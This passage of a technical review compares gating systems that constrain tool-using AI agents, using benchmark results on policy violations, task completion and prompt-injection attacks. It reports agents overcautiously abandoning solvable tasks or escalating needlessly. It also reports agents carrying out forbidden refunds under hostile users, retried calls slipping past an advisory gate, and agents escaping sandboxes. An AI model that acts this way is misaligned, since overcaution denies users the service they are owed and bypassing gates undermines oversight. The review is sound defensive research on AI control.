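| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 42 | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 14% | 2% | 16% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 16% | 5% | 9% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 30% | 12% | 19% |

Soteria removed all 305 violations, and total completion rose in every airline and retail test. But Soteria combines a gate with a verified plan that guides the agent, and much of the improvement came from the plan.

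Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks is the clearest case. Without Soteria, it completed 61 tasks and failed 53, and only 6 of the failures involved a violation. Blocking forbidden calls could therefore have prevented at most 6 failures, yet Opus completed 103 tasks with Soteria. Opus usually failed because it was too cautious. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it passed the customer to a human. In one exchange, it made 11 lookups, found everything it needed and then gave up. With Soteria, the plan specified which tool to call next.

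The retail baseline also looks weak. He et al. ran the models with low reasoning effort where that setting existed, and Opus 4.6 completed 46% of the tasks cleanly. In tests by Kamath et al., the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 77% of a nearly identical set cleanly without a gate. The two teams used different rules and simulated customers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a better baseline would have left Soteria less room for improvement.

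### How much the monitor contributed

To separate the effects of Soteria's parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the result for GPT-5.4-mini, then for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Version | Violations | Completed | Completed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 / 27 | 54% / 58% | 44% / 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 / 24 | 56% / 56% | 46% / 32% |
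| Verified plan with reusable parts | 12 / 22 | 54% / 62% | 50% / 38% |
| The same, plus the monitor | 0 / 0 | 60% / 62% | 60% / 62% |

Verification alone made little difference to the number of violations, because the agent could still depart from the plan. The monitor, which checks each call before it runs, removed the remaining violations. With Gemini, it left total completions at 31 tasks and raised clean completions from 19 to 31. With GPT-5.4-mini, total completions rose by three tasks, but with only one run per task, that could easily be chance.

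The experiment did not test the monitor without the plan, so it cannot show whether the monitor needs the plan's guidance to reach these completion rates. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks calls against rules without offering a plan. He and colleagues translated their rules into AgentSpec's format. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent using AgentSpec completed 50% cleanly and had 8 violations.

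In a further test, they ran four of the systems five times each on these tasks and allowed Soteria three corrections to a failed plan instead of eight:

| System | Completed cleanly (95% interval) | Average violations per run of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 35.2% (27.8 to 42.6) | 30.6 |
| NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call | 37.6% (31.7 to 43.5) | 21.2 |
| AgentSpec | 48.0% (45.5 to 50.5) | 4.4 |
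| Soteria | 50.8% (46.3 to 55.3) | 0 |

Both rule-based systems did much better than no gate. Soteria's lead over AgentSpec in clean completions is small enough to be due to chance, so this test provides little evidence that a verified plan adds much to rule checking for this model.

### What 100% conformance means

Soteria's agents conformed to the coded rules in every run, mostly because the experiment scored them on the same rules that the monitor enforced. The monitor refuses any call that breaks a rule, so for a rule that forbids an action, a score of 100% confirms that the monitor ran before every call and applied the rule correctly. The score excludes violations that the coded rules don't cover.

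Rules that require an action are different because a monitor cannot force an agent to act. Toolathlon, for instance, requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Perfect conformance to that rule therefore reflects the agents' own behavior.

While reviewing the results, He and colleagues also corrected and added to the rules. Leaving known errors in place would have made the safety measure less meaningful, but the revised rules may suit those tasks better than new ones. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since they evaluated their gates on the same tasks throughout. Neither team froze its rules and then tried them on unseen tasks.

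People can also disagree about what the policy forbids. Before the agent cancelled the two bookings in the earlier example, it upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation. He and colleagues call this a workaround the policy does not permit. Yet the benchmark gives full marks only if the database is identical to the one its own solution produces, so that solution presumably includes the upgrade. Whichever reading is right, a gate that checked only the current cabin would allow the cancellation after the upgrade.

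Measuring violations independently of the gate's own rules is more informative. LEANGUARD, a gate with a machine-checked proof, eliminated all violations of its own rules. Sankar and colleagues, who built it, also had a language model read each conversation and flag any executed call that broke the benchmark's written policy, including parts the gate did not cover. The model flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with it, a reduction of about a third.

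The judge was not reliable enough to settle the true rate. It was one of the tested models and graded its own conversations along with the others. In 18 of the 88 flagged conversations that the researchers examined, the judge had objected to switching on roaming although the records showed that the customer's phone was abroad. Other flags concerned requirements outside the coded rules. Some concerned confirmations that the simulated confirmation screen had recorded incorrectly, so the gate allowed calls based on false evidence.

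Wang and colleagues' confirmation gate, ACG, did better on a comparable test. Reviewers independent of the gate found few unsafe tasks remaining.

### Fewer completed tasks, but more clean ones

The Toolathlon results show why the choice of measure matters. The table gives the percentages for the two Claude models as numbers of tasks out of 43.

| Model | Completed without a gate | Of these, completed cleanly | Completed with Soteria, all cleanly |
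|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

With Soteria, Opus completed five fewer tasks overall but three more without a violation, for a total of 5 clean completions. Soteria made the agent better if every rule is binding, but worse if only finished work matters. Across all four models, total completions fell from 31 to 24, while clean completions rose from 9 to 24.

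Which view is right depends on what the rules protect. Some of the Toolathlon rules prevent serious harm, such as one against deleting resources in a live system. Others require careful working habits. In one task, Gemini 3 Flash looked up the results of some experiments and wrote the best one to a file. It broke three rules because it did not look at the folder or check the existing file before writing, and did not read the new file back afterward. Overwriting a partly completed file could destroy someone's work. But if the new file was correct, not reading it back harmed nobody.

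He and colleagues report that failures to check before or after writing were the most common violations on Toolathlon. Many of the 141 violations there were therefore lapses in procedure, and a forbidden airline refund is more serious than most of them. Reporting results separately for each kind of rule would show how much harm the gates prevented in exchange for the lost completions.

### Agent-C, LEANGUARD and MENTOR

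Tests of three other systems add evidence from more models. The table compares an agent with and without each gate. Agent-C's success rate counts only clean completions. LEANGUARD's success rate is the benchmark's ordinary score, and the figures are for the version that tells the agent which rule it broke. For MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues that also suggests the next step, a task is a success only if all five runs followed the manual and finished the job.

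| System | Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | retail, 115 | Qwen3-32B | 62% → 0 | 26% → 53% |
| Agent-C | retail, 115 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% → 0 | 77% → 80% |
| Agent-C | retail, 115 | GPT-5 | 8% → 0 | 71% → 74% |
| Agent-C | airline, 50 | Qwen3-32B | 65% → 0 | 17% → 36% |
| Agent-C | airline, 50 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% → 0 | 42% → 44% |
| Agent-C | airline, 50 | GPT-5 | 29% → 0 | 38% → 43% |
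| LEANGUARD | airline, retail and telecom, 278 | five Qwen models | 2% → 0 | 73% → 71% |
| MENTOR | adapted airline, 44 | GPT-5.4 mini | no separate count | 34% → 61% |
| MENTOR | adapted retail, 57 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | no separate count | 23% → 26% |
| MENTOR | banking, 51 | Llama 3.1 | no separate count | 0% → 76% |

Without a gate, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in over 60% of runs in the Agent-C tests, whereas the Qwen agents in the LEANGUARD tests did so in only 2%. Much of this gap comes from what the researchers counted. Kamath and colleagues, who ran the Agent-C tests, included lookups, such as opening an order before identifying the customer. For LEANGUARD, Sankar and colleagues counted only forbidden calls that ran and changed something, and found at least 33 of them in 28 of 1,390 conversations.

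Refusals are a poor substitute for such a count, and a vendor that reported only refusals could make a gate look far more useful than it was. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls, but these came from twice as many conversations and include repeated attempts at the same action. Invalid calls made up 551 of them, mostly from telecom agents that tried to use tools on the customer's own phone. Two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy accounted for 164, and faults in LEANGUARD's own software for 72.

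Much of the contrast in the last column comes from different measures of success. Agent-C reports clean completions, which should not fall when a gate enforces the scoring rules. LEANGUARD reports ordinary completions, which can fall, and they did slightly. The drop was not statistically significant when the gate gave feedback, but it was significant when the gate refused calls without giving a reason (from 72.7% to 68.9%).

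That comparison helps with a question Reddy and colleagues left open: whether agents benefit from the refusal itself or from the explanation that comes with it. In LEANGUARD's tests, completion was 2 points higher with explanations than with bare refusals, a difference that could be chance. Explanations had a clearer effect on what agents did next. With them, agents met the missing requirement and then properly carried out 9.1% of refused actions, compared with 5.5% without them. Most refused actions never became permitted even with an explanation, and many should not have, because the policy ruled them out altogether.

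MENTOR produced the largest gains, mostly for weak models. Without it, Llama 3.1 did not succeed at any banking task in all five runs, while the stronger Qwen3.6's score rose from 82% to 90% with it. Because the score combines completion with compliance, the results do not separate the effect of blocking from the effect of MENTOR's advice. The airline and retail tasks come from MANTRA, a benchmark by the same research team, but the banking tasks come from an outside benchmark, so MENTOR's success is not confined to the team's own tests. None of the tasks used to test MENTOR involved a conversation with a customer.

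### Deliberate attacks

In most of these tasks, the customer wants something reasonable or at least does not try to trick the agent. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the user seeks something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment method. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the whole harmful plan in 5 of the retail tasks and 2 of the airline tasks. GPT-5 did so in about 4% of retail runs and 2% of airline runs. With Agent-C, neither model carried out the whole plan in any run.

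A run counts as harmful in the paper only if the agent breaks the policy. Agent-C enforces the coded version of that policy, so the zero harmful runs largely follow from the design, like Soteria's conformance score. The ungated results are more informative because they show that a model can behave well with ordinary customers and badly with hostile ones. Sonnet broke at least one rule in 7% of the ordinary retail tasks and 76% of the hostile ones.

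Sankar and colleagues ran a larger test of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions. The attacker either puts them in the request (a direct attack) or hides them in material the agent reads, such as a customer record (an indirect attack). The table shows averages over five Qwen models in seven kinds of application.

| | No gate | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
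| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Agents completed fewer ordinary tasks because the researchers let them read data but not change anything, so the gate blocked legitimate bookings and trades along with malicious ones. In the telecom application, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

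This supports giving an agent read-only access when its job allows it, but does not test the harder case, in which the gate must permit a customer's payment and refuse an attacker's. The small τ-bench attacks come closer, because Agent-C allowed legitimate refunds under the same rules.

### How far the results reach

All five papers report that a gate stops the calls its rules describe, but they differ on how much it helps the agent finish its work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all five draw on the airline and retail tasks of the τ-bench family, so an oddity in these tasks, such as the permissive cancellation tool, affects every result. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, clear rules and tasks that tempt the agent to break them, but found none.

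In the customer-service tests, language models also played the customers. In Soteria's tests, the same model played both the agent and the customer, so changing the model changed both sides of the conversation. Simulated customers follow a script and do not lose money when a gate wrongly refuses them. A real customer might argue for longer, hang up or try another channel.

Another limit is that newer models have since overtaken the most capable ones in these experiments, which include gpt-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models in the studies usually attempted fewer forbidden actions, but not always. On the airline tasks, Opus 4.6 committed 11 violations, compared with 25 to 29 for the three smaller models. On the retail tasks, it committed 17, more than Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. In the prompt-injection tests, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 47% to 74% as the Qwen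 models grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, then fell to 40% with the newer 27-billion-parameter model.

The five papers have also had little peer review. A workshop accepted the one by Reddy and colleagues, and the other four are preprints. All five come from the teams that built the gates, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

None of the five papers reports results from a system that serves real customers. Benchmarks can show whether a gate works when an agent attempts something forbidden, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. The rate may be much lower than on τ²-bench, where many customers ask for things the policy does not allow. Reddy and colleagues tried five gates on WorkBench, a set of cooperative office tasks, and only one of the rules ever applied.

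## What does gating cost, and where does it fit badly?

Someone has to write a gate's rules, and a rule, a model or a person has to decide when its state changes. Each option takes money or time, or reduces accuracy. A state machine can also fit its task badly. It may not let a customer who changes their mind return to an earlier step, and it can be a poor fit for a coding agent, which can do almost anything with a single shell command.

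### Who decides when the state changes?

In the airline machine, code decides most transitions, and the customer decides the one that leads to the cancellation. A coded rule needs almost no compute, but it can use only recorded facts. A person can consider anything, but may take days to answer and stops reading after too many prompts. A language model can judge free text within seconds, but it makes mistakes.

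*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to decide when to open a gate. It represents each τ²-bench policy as a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer or authorising a cancellation. Before the agent answers a customer's message, a second model, the verifier, reads the policy, the graph, the conversation and a saved record of each open request. For each request, it starts at the last saved step and moves forward to the first one that the conversation and tool results do not yet satisfy. It then tells the agent what to do next. If the policy's conditions for a change are met, it opens the gate for the tool that makes the change. Code stores each request's position in the graph and rejects any step that does not exist.

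The table shows the number of tasks in which GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four runs. ToolGuard and PolicyGuard are earlier systems that check only individual tool calls.

| System | What checks the agent | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | nothing | 23 | 68 | 22 |
| ToolGuard | fixed code | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard | a model, when the agent proposes a change | 29 | 69 | 23 |
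| PolicyGuide | a model, at each customer message | 31 | 70 | 70 |

The telecom gain is large. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide did significantly better than no gate, but its lead over PolicyGuard could be due to chance. On the retail tasks, its differences from both no gate and PolicyGuard could be due to chance.

Badly fitting code can make an agent fail at tasks it is allowed to do. ToolGuard raised the single-run success rate from 87% to 97% on airline tasks where the agent had to refuse something, but lowered it from 43% to 21% on those where the agent had to make a permitted change. The four hand-written gates that Reddy and colleagues tested on the same benchmark raised completion, so the quality of the rules matters more than whether code applies them.

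A model's judgement can also fail when a user pressures it. Kang and colleagues ran 20 airline tasks in which a persuasive user invents reasons for a forbidden change. These attacks succeeded in 20% of runs without a gate, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 9% with PolicyGuide. The verifier's instructions limit it to facts from tool results, but nothing enforces that limit.

The tested version of PolicyGuide's gate is also only advisory. It removes the first unauthorised change after each customer message and runs the verifier again, but then lets further attempts through until the customer's next message. When the researchers forced an immediate retry at 13 saved points, all 13 calls ran. With ten retries at each point, all 130 ran. They chose this design so that the agent could recover from a refusal, and they suggest persistent blocking for stricter uses.

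The verifier cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation, on top of the cost of the agent itself. At $0.40 each, verifying 10,000 airline conversations a day would cost $4,000 a day. The verifier also lengthened the average retail conversation from 35 seconds to 194. Most of the expense came from the verifier's written audit, which ran to about 2,200 to 2,500 tokens per call, so shortening the audit would save more than shortening the policy. Using code to check the rules that can be decided from state would save even more, because the verifier would then judge only the rules that code can't check.

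### Violations that happen before a tool call

PolicyGuard's telecom result, 23 tasks compared with 22, shows a limit of any gate on tool calls. Many telecom repairs happen on the customer's phone, so the agent diagnoses the fault, tells the customer what to switch on or off, and asks whether it worked. An agent that skips the diagnosis may never propose a call that the gate could refuse.

Kang and colleagues state the condition formally. Let $P$ be the set of partial conversations that can still end in compliance with the policy. A first deviation is a partial conversation $\tau$ in $P$ followed by an agent action $e$ that takes it outside $P$. Let $D$ be the set of all first deviations that can occur, and $C$ the set of those for which the checker runs before $e$ takes effect. Assuming that the checker is always right and its refusals are binding, the conversation is certain to stay compliant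 exactly when

$$C = D.$$

A gate on database changes covers only deviations that change the database. If the agent has given the customer the wrong instruction, refusing a later call cannot undo it. Complete mediation would have to cover messages as well as tool calls.

This matters more for some policies than for others. By the researchers' count, 27 of the 50 requirements in the telecom documents depend on the order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for retail. An airline can therefore rely mostly on checks made when the agent acts.

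PolicyGuide does not fully meet the condition either. It runs once per customer message, and the agent can take several steps before the next message. In 160 telecom runs with PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right outcome 142 times but followed the required order in only 90 of them. Without a gate, the figures were 79 and 28. Ten of the 18 failures happened because the verifier sent the customer to a human when the agent could still have tried a repair the policy allowed.

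### Who draws the machine?

A developer can write the state machine by hand. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests workflows of this kind, in which each tool lists the tools that must run before it. To book a hospital appointment, for example, the agent must first check the hospital, then the department, then the available times. Software shows the model in advance which steps are not yet open, and rejects any it tries anyway. The developer knows what every line is for, but has to write a new workflow for each kind of request.

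PolicyGuide uses GPT 5.4 to draft its graphs. The model extracts the tools and request types from the policy, plans the procedures, writes a graph for each procedure and connects the graphs. Software then checks that every step is reachable and that every tool that changes data has a step to authorise it. The finished graphs have 158 steps for the airline, 104 for retail and 127 for telecom. The researchers compared each graph with its policy by hand and used it without edits.

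That comparison still takes an expert's time, and one good graph per policy does not show that the next attempt would be as good. When Zhang, Kweon and Han had a model translate the airline policy again, the new rules blocked some correct changes. But once a graph is sound, other models can use it. With the airline graph, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 34 of 50 tasks in all four runs, up from 24 without it.

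The graph itself contributed to the telecom result. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, agents succeeded in all four runs on 27 tasks with the full system, but on only 14 when the verifier had the policy text instead of the graph. Giving the graph directly to the agent, with no verifier, worked badly. The number of tasks on which agents succeeded in all four runs rose only from 10 without help to 13 in telecom, and fell from 23 to 14 on 40 retail tasks.

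*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) automates the design further. From a general description of a task, a model proposes several specialised agents, the states each one works in, and written conditions for moving between states. A model then compares the states in pairs and merges two if their agents' roles are too similar. It restarts the comparison after each merger and stops when no pair qualifies. When the machine runs, a model decides whether an agent's output meets a condition for leaving the state.

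In one test, the researchers used GPT-4o to build five small programs, such as a Snake game, and checked each program on four points:

| System | Checks passed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| MetaAgent | 17 |
| MetaAgent without merging | 13 |
| MetaAgent without returns to an earlier state | 7 |
| MetaGPT, a hand-designed sequence of agents | 7 |

Returning to an earlier state helped because a tester that found a bug could send the work back to the programmer. Designing the machine took only about 5,400 of the 47,800 tokens used on the software tasks, while MetaGPT used about 60,200 in total. But these figures measure the quality of the work on very few tasks and do not cover forbidden actions.

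MetaAgent's merging rule would be unsafe for a gate. In the airline machine, the same agent can handle *collecting* and *awaiting confirmation*, and both states permit only lookups. But a "yes" must lead towards the cancellation only from *awaiting confirmation*. A designer can safely merge two states only if they permit the same actions and lead to equivalent states after every event.

### How many states?

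If the airline used just two states, *reading* and *acting*, a customer's confirmation of any change would make all six of the benchmark's write tools available, so agreeing to an extra bag would also let the agent cancel the booking. A separate execution state for each tool would limit the agent to one tool. The airline machine is stricter because it stores the exact call and allows only that action.

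Splitting the input stage too finely causes a different problem. If the machine has a separate state for each of its eight input fields and asks for them in order, the customer may want to correct any earlier answer. That takes

$$\frac{8 \times 7}{2} = 28$$

backward transitions, and a ninth field adds eight more. The customer may also withdraw or ask an unrelated question at any point. Shi and colleagues give the example of a patient who pauses an appointment booking to ask about a medical condition. In a fixed graph, the developer has to add many transitions to allow this, and a patient who reaches a state without one is stuck.

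Nested states reduce the number of transitions. One large state contains several smaller ones, and a transition from the large state works from anywhere inside it. The airline machine could group its first four states:

```
before execution:
    contains  collecting, policy check, awaiting confirmation, ready
    customer changes a field -> discard confirmation; go to collecting
    customer withdraws       -> discard stored action; go to closed unchanged

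executing:
    outside the group, so neither transition applies
```

When a change returns the machine to *collecting*, the runtime should keep the answers that the change does not affect, so that a customer who corrects a date does not have to give their account number again. If the customer asks an unrelated question, the runtime can record the current inner state, answer the question and resume from that state.

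Shi and colleagues tested how well FlowAgent handles such customers by simulating users who changed their requests, skipped steps or avoided the agent's questions. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates on three sets of workflows, as judged by another language model. The comparison agents had the workflow only in their prompt, and the figure shown for them is for the best of three formats.

| Workflows | FlowAgent, ordinary users | Prompt only, ordinary users | FlowAgent, disruptive users | Prompt only, disruptive users |
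|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 68% | 63% | 32% | 18% |
| STAR | 43% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| SGD | 33% | 35% | 7% | 4% |

FlowAgent's success rate fell by more than half on all three sets, though the paper describes the decline as slight. With disruptive users, FlowAgent still did better than the prompts did, so its controls were not the only cause of the decline. In a separate test with such users, removing the binding checks made little difference on two of the three sets. Removing the advance warnings as well lowered success on the in-house set from 56% to 44%.

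If a user changes their mind about which hospital to book, and the software has stored only that the agent checked a hospital, the check of the first hospital also unlocks a booking at the second. The software has to store each completed step with the data it applied to, as it must for a confirmation.

In some tasks, an agent can repair a mistake without returning to an earlier state. MarkovSim, the engineering agent that Lei and colleagues built, may find during a check that a part of the model it finished earlier is wrong. It then stays at the current step, writes a repair that removes the faulty part and rebuilds whatever depended on it, and checks the affected parts again. This works for a simulation model, which the agent can rebuild at will, but not for a refund that has already reached a customer.

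Evidence on the best number of states is mixed. Wu and colleagues tested StateFlow on household tasks in a text game, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. Replacing a seven-state machine with a ten-state one raised success from 83% to 89% and cut the cost by 15%. Much of the gain came from separating the search for an object from picking it up. MetaAgent, by contrast, did better after merging states. Both results make sense if a split helps when it separates different kinds of work and hurts when it only adds a handover. For a gate, a new state is worth maintaining when it changes what the agent may do or what an event such as "yes" means, while other distinctions can stay in the stored data.

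### Does structure hold back stronger models?

In 2024, the case for structure was based on both success and cost. Wu and colleagues compared StateFlow with ReAct, which repeats one long prompt containing worked examples, on 1,034 database questions. The table shows the results.

| Model | ReAct: success | ReAct: cost | StateFlow: success | StateFlow: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | $17.73 | 64% | $3.82 |
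| GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | $147 | 69% | $36 |

Most of the saving came from shorter prompts. The ReAct prompt had 2,043 tokens, while StateFlow's longest instruction for a single state had about 400. Such savings may be smaller now that model providers can store a repeated prompt and charge less for it. About 86% to 88% of the input to PolicyGuide's verifier was stored this way.

Better instructions also explain part of StateFlow's success. When the researchers rewrote the ReAct prompt to follow StateFlow's order of steps, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 58%, gaining about half as much as it did with StateFlow. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse with the rewritten prompt than with the original, but it still improved with StateFlow.

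One objection to a workflow is that it holds the agent to the method its designer thought was good. StateFlow's database machine always lists the tables first, even if the question names the right one. A more capable model may find a shorter route or handle a case the designer never considered, but a strict machine would prevent both.

Results from 2026 support both sides. PolicyGuide more than tripled the number of telecom tasks that GPT 5.4 completed reliably, even though that model was far more capable than the ones in the StateFlow tests. Soteria's plans helped Claude Opus 4.6 complete far more retail tasks. Lei and colleagues report that MarkovSim passed 16 of 18 runs on six engineering problems, which shows that a structured agent can finish long jobs, but not that a less structured one would have failed.

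On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide's workflow raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's reliable completions from 36 to 39, but a check on each change produced the same gain. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed its project plans without a gate when the rule was explicit. Opus 4.6 completed fewer Toolathlon tasks in total with Soteria than without it.

The objection is strongest against machines that dictate how to do the work. A gate on consequential actions lets the agent search, reason and experiment in any order until it tries to change something. The machine should enforce an order of steps when the policy itself requires one, such as diagnosis before a telecom repair. Developers can test any other guidance by removing it and measuring whether the agent completes fewer tasks. They should not remove a gate on the same evidence, because a model that completes more tasks may still attempt a forbidden payment.

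### Coding agents

The airline tool `cancel_reservation` has one effect, which its name describes. A coding agent's shell tool can list a folder, delete it, install software or send a file across the internet, so a gate can't predict the effect of a call from the tool's name. The text of the command may not be enough either, because the effect of `python build.py` depends on the contents of the file, which the agent may have just written. No program can determine for every possible script whether running it would delete something, so a gate that checks commands must miss some dangerous ones or refuse some harmless ones.

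Claude Code handles this with permission modes, which its documentation describes and which work like states:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Planning | reading and exploring the project, but no edits to its source files |
| Ask | reading; edits and most other commands need approval |
| Accept edits | reading and changes to files in the project |
| Automatic | actions that a classifier model accepts |

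The user moves the program from one mode to another, for example by approving a plan. Deny rules apply in every mode, like a guard on every state. In automatic mode, a model judges each action and has the same weakness as PolicyGuide's verifier. The other modes are only as reliable as the user's attention and the program's ability to recognise a command.

OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes two separate settings. One controls whether commands can only read, can write within the project folder, or can act without restrictions. The other controls when Codex must stop and ask the user, for instance when a command needs access outside those limits. A user can therefore let the agent work for long periods without prompts and still limit what it can do.

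In a sandbox, the operating system controls which files a process can change and which network addresses it can reach, whatever the command is called. If a script such as `build.py` tries to overwrite a file outside the project, the write fails. The same limits apply to any program the script starts, so the gate doesn't need to predict what the script will do.

Inside the sandbox, the agent can still delete a day's unsaved work or write faulty code. The sandbox's limits can also fail. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in 2026 tests had reached outside systems by unintended routes. Credentials for a live system should therefore stay out of the sandbox.

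Some steps in software work have clearer boundaries than a shell command. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) proposes a language for describing development workflows, with gates that control the order of steps and who has authority to take them. It separates the producer of a change from its reviewer. It is much easier for a gate to check that a different person or agent approved a change than to check what a script will do.

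### Gates for three agents

The following choices are illustrative and assume a refund agent for an airline, a research agent that writes reports from websites and a company's files, and a coding agent that works on a live product.

| | Refunds | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | cancellation and payment | sending or publishing a report; outgoing web requests | changes to shared code; release to customers |
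| Control states | the nine airline states | *public search*, *private reading*, *awaiting approval*, *sending* | *planning*, *sandboxed work*, *review*, *release* |
| What code decides | eligibility, amount and matching confirmation | whether the network is open; recipient and file | sandbox limits, test results and the exact version |
| What a person decides | whether to accept the refund terms | whether the report may go out | whether to merge and release |
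| What the agent may do freely | look up the customer's records | search and read in any order | edit and run code in a separate copy |

Refunds justify the full state machine because most of the rules can be checked against recorded state, mistakes involve money, and each conversation has only one or two consequential actions. A language model can interpret the customer's stated reason for cancelling, but code should make the final decision from the recorded facts. The customer then sees one prompt showing the amount they will receive.

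The research agent needs far less structure. A fixed sequence of searches would prevent it from following an unexpected lead, and reading a public page makes no change that a person needs to confirm. Combining private files with network access is dangerous because a search query can contain confidential text. The machine can start in *public search*, without access to the files. When the agent moves to *private reading*, the runtime closes the network and does not reopen it in that session. This is inconvenient if the agent finds something in a private document that it needs to look up online. A person can then approve the exact wording of a query or start a new session without the files. Before the report is sent, the person approves the recipient and the finished file together.

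The coding agent should not ask about every command. If it runs 200 commands in a session and a person spends 10 seconds on each prompt, approvals take 33 minutes, and the person will probably stop reading the prompts long before the session ends. In *sandboxed work*, the agent can edit, test and fail as often as necessary in a copy that contains no customer data or live credentials. The machine moves to *review* when a separate test service reports its results for a specific version of the code. If a reviewer rejects that version, the machine returns to *sandboxed work*. If the code changes after approval, the approval lapses. A release service with its own credentials publishes only the approved version, and any change to the live database needs a separate confirmation that shows which records the change will alter or delete.
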